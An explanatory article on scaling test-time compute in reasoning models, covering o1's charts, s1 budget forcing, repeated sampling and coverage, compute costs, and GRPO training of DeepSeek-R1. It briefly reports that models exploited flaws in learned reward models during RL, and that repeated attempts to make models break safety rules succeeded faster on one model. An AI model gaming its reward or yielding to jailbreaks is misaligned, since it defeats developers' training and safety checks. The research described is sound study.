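# Scaling test-time compute in reasoning models, and whether longer interaction does the same for agents

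## Reasoning models and the ways they spend compute

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work on a problem before it gives an answer. OpenAI made the idea popular with o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1. These models do better on hard questions in mathematics, programming and science when they write more intermediate text, so users can often get a better answer from the same model by letting it use more computation. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) advises readers not to take the word "reasoning" literally, and uses "reasoning model" only for a model that outputs a step-by-step trace on the way to its answer.

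### Tokens, training and agents

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The web pages collected for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, which must happen one after another.

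What the model computes depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of existing text. A pretrained model can already write a chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, if a user asks for one. Each token of that text becomes input to the next run, so the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. Without a chain of thought, it would have to get from question to answer in the few runs that the answer itself takes.

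Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model to write better chains. It repeats three stages, which Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, call generation, assessment and training. The model writes one or more complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem in a batch. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward, and an update to the parameters makes the well-rewarded rollouts more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or running a test suite on the code. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, contrast this with pretraining, which uses a fixed body of text. In RL the model writes its own training data and must write new rollouts after each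 update, because the old ones came from a model with different parameters.

An agent is a model that acts in steps on an environment, such as a web browser or a terminal, and sees the result of each step. A coding agent might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Gholipour and colleagues write such an attempt as

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_H, o_H)

where x is the task, each a is something the model produced (reasoning, a call to a tool, an action), each o is the observation that came back, and H is the number of turns. A plain reasoning problem has no observations in it, only a question, a long text and an answer. The software around an agent, its harness, runs the tools, manages what text the model sees and decides when to stop. It often sets a maximum for H, the interaction horizon.

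### Three quantities that people call scaling

"Scaling" a reasoning model may mean giving it more RL training, more computation per answer, or more steps in an environment. Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one addition or multiplication.

| Quantity | Unit | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for RL training | FLOPs, or hours of accelerator time | The developer | Once per model, before release |
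| Test-time compute per answer | Tokens, money or time | Whoever runs or queries the model | Again for every question |
| Steps in an environment | Actions, each with its observation | Whoever runs the agent, in tokens and in waiting for tools | During each task, one step after another |

The Oxford philosopher Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. In the case Ord examines, most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. A company pays for training once, but it pays for the longer chains on every request, so selling more answers does not reduce their cost per answer.

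The number of steps an agent takes doesn't determine how much compute it uses, because one step may be a 20-token command and another may be several thousand tokens of reasoning followed by a command. According to Gholipour and colleagues, an agent's rollout uses compute and time in three ways: generating tokens, repeatedly processing a context that grows with every observation, and waiting for tools or the environment. The rollouts in RL training are also chains of thought or sequences of steps, so training on longer ones takes more compute in every round.

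### The o1 announcement

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 and announced the immediate release of an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT. OpenAI attributed o1's results to a large-scale RL algorithm that trained the model to use its chain of thought well. The leading example was the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematics students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt per problem. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. o1 therefore already used test-time compute in two ways at launch, by generating a longer chain of thought and by sampling many chains for the same problem.

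The gains varied by task. GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and o1 scored less than three points higher. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks.

Two small charts in the announcement drew the most attention. Both plot accuracy on the AIME, measured as pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt), against compute. The left chart uses compute for RL training, and the right chart uses test-time compute. In both, accuracy rises with compute along a roughly straight line.

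The horizontal axes are logarithmic, which changes what a straight line means. An equal distance to the right multiplies compute by an equal factor. A straight line then has the form

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute)

and b is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase. Ord reads each axis as covering a factor of about 100, over which accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% with test-time compute and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute, half the slope. On the test-time chart b is thus about 30. If one unit of compute gives 20%, ten units give 50% and a hundred give 80%, and the second thirty points cost ten times as much as the first thirty. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the line has to bend eventually. Ord takes it for the middle of an S-shaped curve.

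Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many readers overrated o1's straight line, since steady progress on this kind of chart requires exponentially more compute. It adds that running an ordinary model hundreds or thousands of times on a problem and keeping the best attempt also gives a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80% accuracy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) made the same comparison the day after o1's launch, using an example from its own puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle, checked them automatically, and found the same log-linear relation. The shape of o1's curve is therefore weak evidence that longer chains of thought use compute any better than repeated sampling does. A fair test would compare both methods on one chart at the same cost, and OpenAI did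 not publish one.

OpenAI also withheld the numbers on the horizontal axes, so outsiders couldn't tell how much compute each point represented. A later version of the chart, which Ord reproduces, gives only relative values. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed a summary written by the model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep an unaltered chain that it could monitor. Developers couldn't set the amount of test-time compute either. ARC Prize complained about this and argued that a single benchmark score means little for a system whose score depends on how much compute it may use. In ARC Prize's own runs on 400 public puzzles, o1-preview scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21%, but took 70 hours where Sonnet took 30 minutes.

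Game-playing programs set the precedent for spending compute at test time. According to Brown's Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, the Go program AlphaGo Zero reaches superhuman strength only when it searches during play. Brown's own poker program, Libratus, refined its strategy in real time and beat four of the world's top players in January 2017 (MIT Technology Review, *Noam Brown*). Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that in the board game Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in test-time search. Language models had no equivalent yet in 2023, when Brown told Imbue in an interview that their inference cost was "still fixed".

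### What a token costs

Tokens are a convenient unit of compute for a single model, but a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. To compare models, researchers still commonly use a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues that generating one token takes about 2N FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters. The factor of two arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition during matrix multiplication. Many current models send each token through only some of their parameters, and for these models N counts only the active ones. *Beyond Repeated Sampling (2026)* uses the rule to show that a small helper model adds less than 0.3% to the compute needed for 128 attempts by a larger one.

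Take a model with 30 billion active parameters. Each token costs 2 × 30 billion, or 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs.

| Output | Tokens | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 500 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| One long chain of thought | 20,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 64 such chains | 1,280,000 | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The long chain uses 40 times as much compute as the short answer, and the 64 chains use 2,560 times as much. The parameters are the same in every row.

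The rule leaves out attention, the part of the computation in which the model looks back over the preceding text. Kaplan and colleagues give the fuller formula for a standard model:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + 2 · n_layer · n_ctx · d_model

Here n_layer is the number of layers, d_model their width and n_ctx the length of the text. A model with 48 layers of width 7,168 has about 30 billion parameters. The second term adds less than 1% to the compute for a 500-token text and about 23% at 20,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, a length an agent can reach after many observations, it would be more than twice the first term. The simple rule is good enough for short and medium chains, but it increasingly underestimates the compute as chains get longer.

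FLOPs also predict waiting time poorly. With enough hardware, 64 separate chains finish in about the time the slowest one takes, whereas a single chain 64 times as long takes at least 64 times as long to generate. Brown says that because a chain of thought is serial, delay eventually becomes the bottleneck, while parallel attempts finish sooner but use compute less efficiently.

The gap between FLOPs and time shows up in training too. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training on a token takes about 6N FLOPs, because the backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice the computation of the forward pass. If one round of RL uses 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, all 20,000 tokens long, the model above needs about 10¹⁹ FLOPs to generate the rollouts and about three times that to learn from them. Yet Gholipour and colleagues measured generation at 49% to 58%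 of the time of a training step, and they cite other systems where it took 70% to over 90%. Generation takes so long because the model has to write its tokens one after another, and the update often has to wait for the longest rollouts in the batch.

### Effort settings and long-running agents

Many products now let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, which o1's first users could not do. As of late 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation lists effort levels from "none" to "max", though its current top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not accept "none". OpenAI's models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Customers cannot read these tokens but pay for them at the same rate as output. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* introduced a similar setting called "thinking_level". Anthropic's Claude app also offers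 the choice to people who don't use an API, through an effort menu next to the send button.

These levels are looser than a budget in tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes effort as a behavioural signal and warns that the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 do not produce the same amount of thinking as those of its predecessor. Two models set to "high" may therefore do quite different amounts of thinking. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers that the default level, "high", already provides most of the gain, and that "max" often brings only a small improvement over the level below it.

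The compute used on a single task has grown a great deal since 2024. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while current agent set-ups run for days or weeks. Anthropic recommends its "xhigh" level for agent and coding tasks that last over 30 minutes and use millions of tokens. By the simple rule, which leaves out attention, generating five million tokens with the 30-billion-parameter model above takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, ten thousand times as many as the short answer.

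Much of an agent's work in such a run consists of searching, editing files, running programs and reading the results. The effort setting affects these actions as well as the agent's reasoning. Anthropic notes that lower effort also means fewer and terser tool calls, so a developer who raises the setting may get longer reasoning, more steps, or both. If the agent then does better, the developer can't tell from the setting alone which of them helped. The o1 charts showed accuracy rising with the logarithm of the compute spent on reasoning, which leaves open whether taking more steps in an environment has the same effect.

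## Thinking longer and sampling more

A model can use more compute on a question in two ways. In sequential scaling, it writes one longer chain of thought, which gives it more reasoning to draw on when it answers. In parallel scaling, it makes several independent attempts, and some procedure chooses or combines the answers. Extra attempts give the model more chances to answer correctly, but they help little unless the procedure can pick out the good ones. OpenAI used both methods to raise o1's score on the AIME.

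### One longer chain

A model generates each token of a chain using the tokens before it, so a longer chain lets it build on more intermediate results. The model can also check its work, for instance by substituting a solution into the original equation, and switch methods when one isn't working. But the extra tokens don't always help, because the model can also build on a mistake, and it may repeat itself.

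A reasoning model normally ends its own chain by generating a marker that closes the reasoning, and then writes its answer. To plot accuracy against length, experimenters have to override that choice. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to do this, called budget forcing. The experimenter sets a maximum or a minimum number of reasoning tokens. If a chain reaches the maximum, the software inserts the closing marker and the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. If the model starts to close its reasoning before the minimum, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" to the chain, and the model continues. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its reasoning. After the added "Wait", it rereads the word and corrects the count to three.

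Muennighoff and colleagues also wanted to know how little training a model needs for this to work. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, about half of them from one large set of mathematics problems, and had a Google reasoning model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They threw out badly formatted examples and most of the questions that either of two ordinary models could solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains. Then they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to reproduce the 1,000 chains, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Training on all 59,029 questions took over 50 times as many chip-hours and gave about the same scores. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave a clearly lower score on the AIME, 36.7%.

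| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

The AIME set has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Training raised the model's score from 8 correct answers to 15, and budget forcing added two more. The gains flattened by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The model's context window, the maximum length of text it can process, is another limit. The choice of word made little difference on this test. With two interruptions, "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word each gave 50.0%, a gap of one problem.

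Making a chain longer is different from selecting chains that happen to be long. Muennighoff and colleagues also resampled until every chain was shorter than a set limit, and accuracy was higher under tighter limits. They suspect the model writes short chains when its approach is right from the start, and long ones when it has made mistakes and has to backtrack.

### How much of the curve comes from cutting chains short

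The s1 chart shows accuracy rising with reasoning length, and Muennighoff and colleagues presented it as the first open reproduction of o1's test-time curve. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) argued that nearly all of the rise comes from capping the reasoning length and hardly any from adding "Wait" to extend it. When the cap is low, the model has to answer before it has finished reasoning, so it gets problems wrong that it would otherwise get right. Wu found the same rising curve after cutting several other models short, including ordinary Qwen models that had never been trained on long chains of thought.

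Adding "Wait" had much less effect. s1's accuracy rose at the fourth addition and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to one problem. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains scored 77.8% with zero, one or two additions, and it repeated its previous answer about 98% of the time. Wu argues that a limit can only lower a model's accuracy from its normal level, whereas test-time compute is meant to raise it.

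A larger, more recent experiment supports much of this. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open reasoning model, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 under a series of token limits, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Token limit | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Responses that hit the limit | 100% | 95% | 67% | 33% | 7% |

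Up to 32k tokens, accuracy stays close to the share of responses that finish. At 16k, a third finish and a third are correct, and at 32k both figures are about two thirds. Most of the scaling in the accuracy row, which looks impressive on a logarithmic axis, therefore reflects how many tokens the model needs to finish these problems.

Some unfinished chains of thought already contain enough for a correct answer. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced the model to answer after 4k tokens, accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the AIME, 14.5 on a programming benchmark and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA questions are multiple-choice, but guessing explains only part of that gain. On the AIME, the model usually hadn't worked out the answer by then.

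They also tried the reverse on a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning under a cap of 4k tokens per rollout. This version beat the original by 34.8 points at 4k but fell 30.2 points behind at 64k, because it rarely used the extra tokens. Removing its final answer and adding "Wait" up to four times made it write more, but with a 64k limit its AIME accuracy did not change. On the other two benchmarks it gained 2.7 and 5.0 points. Whether a longer chain helps depends heavily on how the model learned to write chains. Asking for a given length doesn't remove this dependence. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained on such instructions largely ignore them, and s1 could not reliably count its own tokens even after training to do so.

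### Choosing among many attempts

Separate attempts at a problem differ because software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. How the attempts are used depends on what is available to judge them.

Majority voting needs no judge, because the software just returns the most common final answer. As attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the answer that a single attempt is most likely to reach, by any chain of reasoning. Suppose the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10%. A vote over enough attempts is then almost always right. But if a common mistake comes up 40% of the time, the vote will almost certainly return that mistake, and extra compute makes the result worse. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers, so it doesn't work directly for essays or programs.

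Best-of-N takes N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The score may come from a learned verifier, or reward model, a second model trained to estimate whether a solution is right. An outcome verifier scores the finished solution, and a process verifier scores each step. A learned verifier can pick out a rare correct answer that would lose a vote, but it also makes errors. With more attempts, it is more likely that at least one wrong solution gets a high score.

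Answers to some tasks can be checked exactly. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the required one. A system that samples several attempts can then return any that passes, so it succeeds whenever at least one is correct.

### Coverage and the logarithmic curve

With an exact check, the chance of success follows from elementary probability. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

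pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The average of this over a set of problems is the coverage: the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers don't know p, so they make a larger number of attempts N, count the C correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is 53%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the first formula would give 49%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

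Coverage measures usable performance only when there is a way to recognise the correct attempt. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has p = 0.001 on every problem and a pass@1,000 of 63%. It would be useless in the exam, because it would produce a thousand guesses per problem with no sign of which, if any, was right. The same score would be useful on programming tasks with thorough test suites, because the tests would find the working program.

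For a single problem, coverage rises steeply and then levels off. Average coverage across problems of different difficulty follows a different pattern, as an example with three problems shows.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

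The average gains 32 points from 10 attempts to 100, and another 30 from 100 to 1,000. A problem reaches a 50% chance of being solved after about 0.7/p attempts, which is 7, 69 and 693 for these three. Those numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase in attempts makes roughly one more problem likely to be solved. The line has to flatten after 1,000 attempts because hardly anything is left to solve, but it would stay straight for longer if there were more problems, with success rates spread over many powers of ten.

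This is one explanation of a logarithmic curve, but it applies only to parallel scaling, because the tokens of a single chain are not independent attempts. The straight line for o1 with one chain of thought needs a different explanation.

### Repeated sampling in practice

The standard demonstration is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, July 2024), which came out two months before o1. (The first author is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown.) The team sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem on four benchmarks in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. They also made up to 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, with each attempt a complete run of a coding agent. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt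 system at the time solved 43%.

Very weak models gained most in relative terms. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems, and a 160-million-parameter model went from 0.27% to 57% on the MATH benchmark. Other models from the same family as the latter solved no competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts. This also fits the formula, because more attempts don't help when p is zero or close to it.

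A cheap model with several attempts could also beat an expensive one with a single attempt. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These are 2024 prices and models, but the method of comparison is right because it holds the task and the harness constant and counts the total cost.

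The results were much less encouraging where no exact check existed. On MATH, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts, and the one that improved most from there to 10,000 raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting misses a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 attempts, and this reward model did not identify such answers either.

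To test whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains that ended in the right answer on a set of grade-school word problems. They judged over 90% of the chains sound, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to identify. OpenAI's learned scorer improved o1's results on the AIME, which suggests that the limit on how much selection can help is not fixed. Exact checks have faults too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. In the programming contest set, the tests rejected known correct solutions for 35 of 122 problems.

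Brown and colleagues described their coverage curves with a fitted formula but did not explain its shape. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, took up that puzzle. On each separate problem, they pointed out, the chance of failure should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, and they confirmed that it does in the original data. Yet the average over problems improves far more slowly, following

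−log(coverage) ≈ a · k^(−b)

They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the benchmark has a particular mix of very hard problems, with the density of success rates p behaving like p^(b−1) near zero. A small share of problems with tiny success rates then slows the whole curve, as the third column did in the example above.

The explanation also covers an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get models to break their safety rules, the attempts succeeded faster on one model, Llama 3 8B, than the formula predicts. No prompt had an extremely low success rate on that model, so none slowed the average. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the mix of success rates to forecast the curve. On artificial data, their method matched the usual curve-fitting with a hundredth to a ten-thousandth of the sampling.

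### Problem size, success and length

Success rates can easily spread over several powers of ten when problems differ in size. Laber, Shafi and colleagues measured this in September 2026 on five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). DeepSeek made these models by training existing open models on R1's outputs, without applying reinforcement learning to them. The Qwen-based ones learned from about 800,000 samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

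The models had to add up n numbers, decide whether n brackets nest properly, tell whether a string of n digits contains an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list of n. Laber and colleagues varied n from 2 to 500, with 100 random instances of each size. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate for the smallest conceivable problem, p∞ is the rate for very large ones (about half for some yes-or-no tasks, where a model can guess), and ν sets how quickly the rate falls as problems grow. A larger ν means a model can handle larger problems. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling a model's size multiplied ν by about 1.6.

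Success rates would decline exponentially if a model had a small, constant chance ε of going wrong on each item, since its chance of getting through n items without error would be (1 − ε)^n. Laber and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it connects their result with the coverage example. Suppose for simplicity that the smallest model's success rate on addition starts at 100% and falls towards zero. The rate then drops tenfold for every 61 numbers added to the list, so lists of 61, 122 and 182 numbers would have success rates of about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the same three as in the table. A benchmark whose problems vary evenly in size would produce a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. The exponential decline also means that the number of attempts needed for one success grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

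The models wrote more for larger problems, but length grew more slowly than problem size. Among correct answers, average length grew as n^α, where n is problem size and α ranged from 0.41 to 0.89 depending on task and model. For finding an item in a list, α was about 0.55, so a list ten times as long got about 3.5 times as many tokens, or roughly a third as many per item. Larger models solved larger problems but did not consistently use fewer tokens. Assuming two FLOPs per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 47 times as much compute as the 1.5-billion-parameter one to write the same number of tokens.

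The tasks are artificial, and the models are based on early-2025 work. Laber and colleagues also did not lengthen or shorten any reasoning chains themselves, so their results describe how much the models wrote by default and don't show whether more tokens would have let them solve the large instances.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A fixed token budget, say enough for 128 attempts, can be divided between work done in sequence and work done in parallel. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known early answer to how to divide it in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, where they found that the best split depends on how hard the problem is for the model. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model that predates reasoning models, on 500 MATH problems. They sampled 2,048 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems by success rate into five equal groups.

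Models of that generation were bad at correcting themselves when merely told to, so Snell and colleagues trained theirs on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The trained model's accuracy rose gradually over successive revisions, even beyond the four it had trained on. But it also changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote still had to choose the best answer.

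With 128 generations per problem, the model did best on easy problems when it used them all in one sequence of revisions, and on harder problems when it divided them among several parallel sequences. The proposed explanation is that a first attempt at an easy problem is usually nearly right and needs only repair, while a hard problem may need a different approach. Choosing the best split for each difficulty group matched or beat ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 generations instead of 256.

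Snell and colleagues found a similar pattern when a process verifier guided a step-by-step search. Their beam search generated several possible next steps, kept the highest-scoring ones and continued from those. It beat best-of-N on small budgets but often did worse on large ones. On easy problems, more search even lowered accuracy, because it found solutions that scored well but were wrong, some only a step or two long. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no method made much progress.

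The fourfold saving leaves out the compute used to sort the problems by difficulty. Sorting took 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the largest budget in the comparison. Snell and colleagues acknowledged the omission and called for ways to estimate difficulty with less compute. Reasoning models avoid part of this problem by controlling when they stop, so their chains are longer on some questions than on others.

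Snell and colleagues also compared test-time compute with a larger model. Suppose a model with M times as many parameters trains on the same text. Pretraining costs about 6N FLOPs per token and generation about 2N, so the larger model multiplies both bills by M. A developer who keeps the small model can put the whole difference into generation, and can then afford to multiply the tokens per question by

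M + 3 · (D_pretrain / D_inference) · (M − 1)

where the two D's are the total numbers of tokens in pretraining and in use. With M = 14, a model that generates 0.16 tokens in its lifetime for every token of pretraining can spend 258 times as many tokens per question. If it generates 22 for every token of pretraining, the factor is only 16. In the comparison, the small model with extra test-time compute generally won on easy and medium problems and where use was light. The model 14 times larger usually won on the hardest problems and where use was heavy. So extra attempts or revisions could replace a larger model only on problems that the small one could already sometimes solve.

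Results since then have not produced a general rule for dividing the budget. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that majority voting over 64 attempts did not match s1's longer chains, but the votes came from the original Qwen model, which lacked s1's training. When they applied parallel methods to s1 itself, a tree search with a process verifier scaled better than further lengthening, partly because responses to 12 of the 30 problems exceeded the context window when the prompt allowed up to 512 steps.

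The best split also depends on whether tokens or time are scarce. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a successor of s1 on MATH500, comparing longer chains, produced by budget forcing, with majority votes over chains of fixed length. Longer chains reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because the chains ran in parallel. In September 2026, Laber and colleagues still described the choice between sequential and parallel scaling as an active debate.

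### What a straight line costs

Steady gains along a straight line like o1's require exponentially more compute, as Ord stressed in the Forethought essay on such charts. Ord noted that this exponential growth is typical of brute force, though refined methods can show it too. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. Each task cost about $3,000, while an untrained person would do it for about $3.

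A method that only reduces the compute required by a constant factor shifts the whole line to the left. Ord considers that modest progress and would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher ceiling. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that can't affect their choice, halves the exponent in the compute required and so doubles the slope.

The price of a given score also falls over time. Ord estimated in January 2025 that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold and compute itself became 1.4 times cheaper, which together cut the price about fourfold. Five years at that rate would cut it by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, bringing the $3,000 task down to about $3. If scores rise as steeply as o1's, which gained about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold fall in price adds 30 · log₁₀ 4, or about 18 points,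 each year for the same money, as long as that trend continues.

Someone who needs the higher score today still has to pay for all the extra compute. The factor of four is uncertain because Ord based the algorithmic part on trends in training and did not know whether inference would improve faster or more slowly. Measured prices for a fixed score are a better guide than that estimate.

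## How reinforcement learning rollouts teach a model to think longer

s1 learned to write long chains of thought by copying 1,000 of them from another model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no chains to copy. DeepSeek took its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained it only on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Its responses became about eight times longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

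### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes a training round in enough detail to follow. Each round covered 512 problems. The prompt included instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, but no advice on how to reason. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each problem, or 8,192 per round.

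An automatic check then scored every rollout. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Rollouts that used the tags properly earned a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it had seen models exploit flaws in such reward models during large-scale RL.

The software split each round's 8,192 rollouts at random into 16 batches and updated the parameters once per batch. Guo and colleagues call each update a step, so their 10,400 steps took 650 rounds and about 5.3 million rollouts.

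To decide which rollouts to encourage, the algorithm compares each one with the others for the same problem. A success means little on a problem that the model always solves and a lot on one that it almost never solves. DeepSeek had introduced this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If a group of G rollouts has rewards r₁, …, r_G, rollout i gets the advantage

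A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Leave the format reward aside and suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the 4 correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the 12 wrong ones.

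| Correct out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all 16 rollouts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (a tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This happens often on hard problems. All 16 rollouts fail 19% of the time when the model's success rate is 10%, and 85% of the time when it is 1%.

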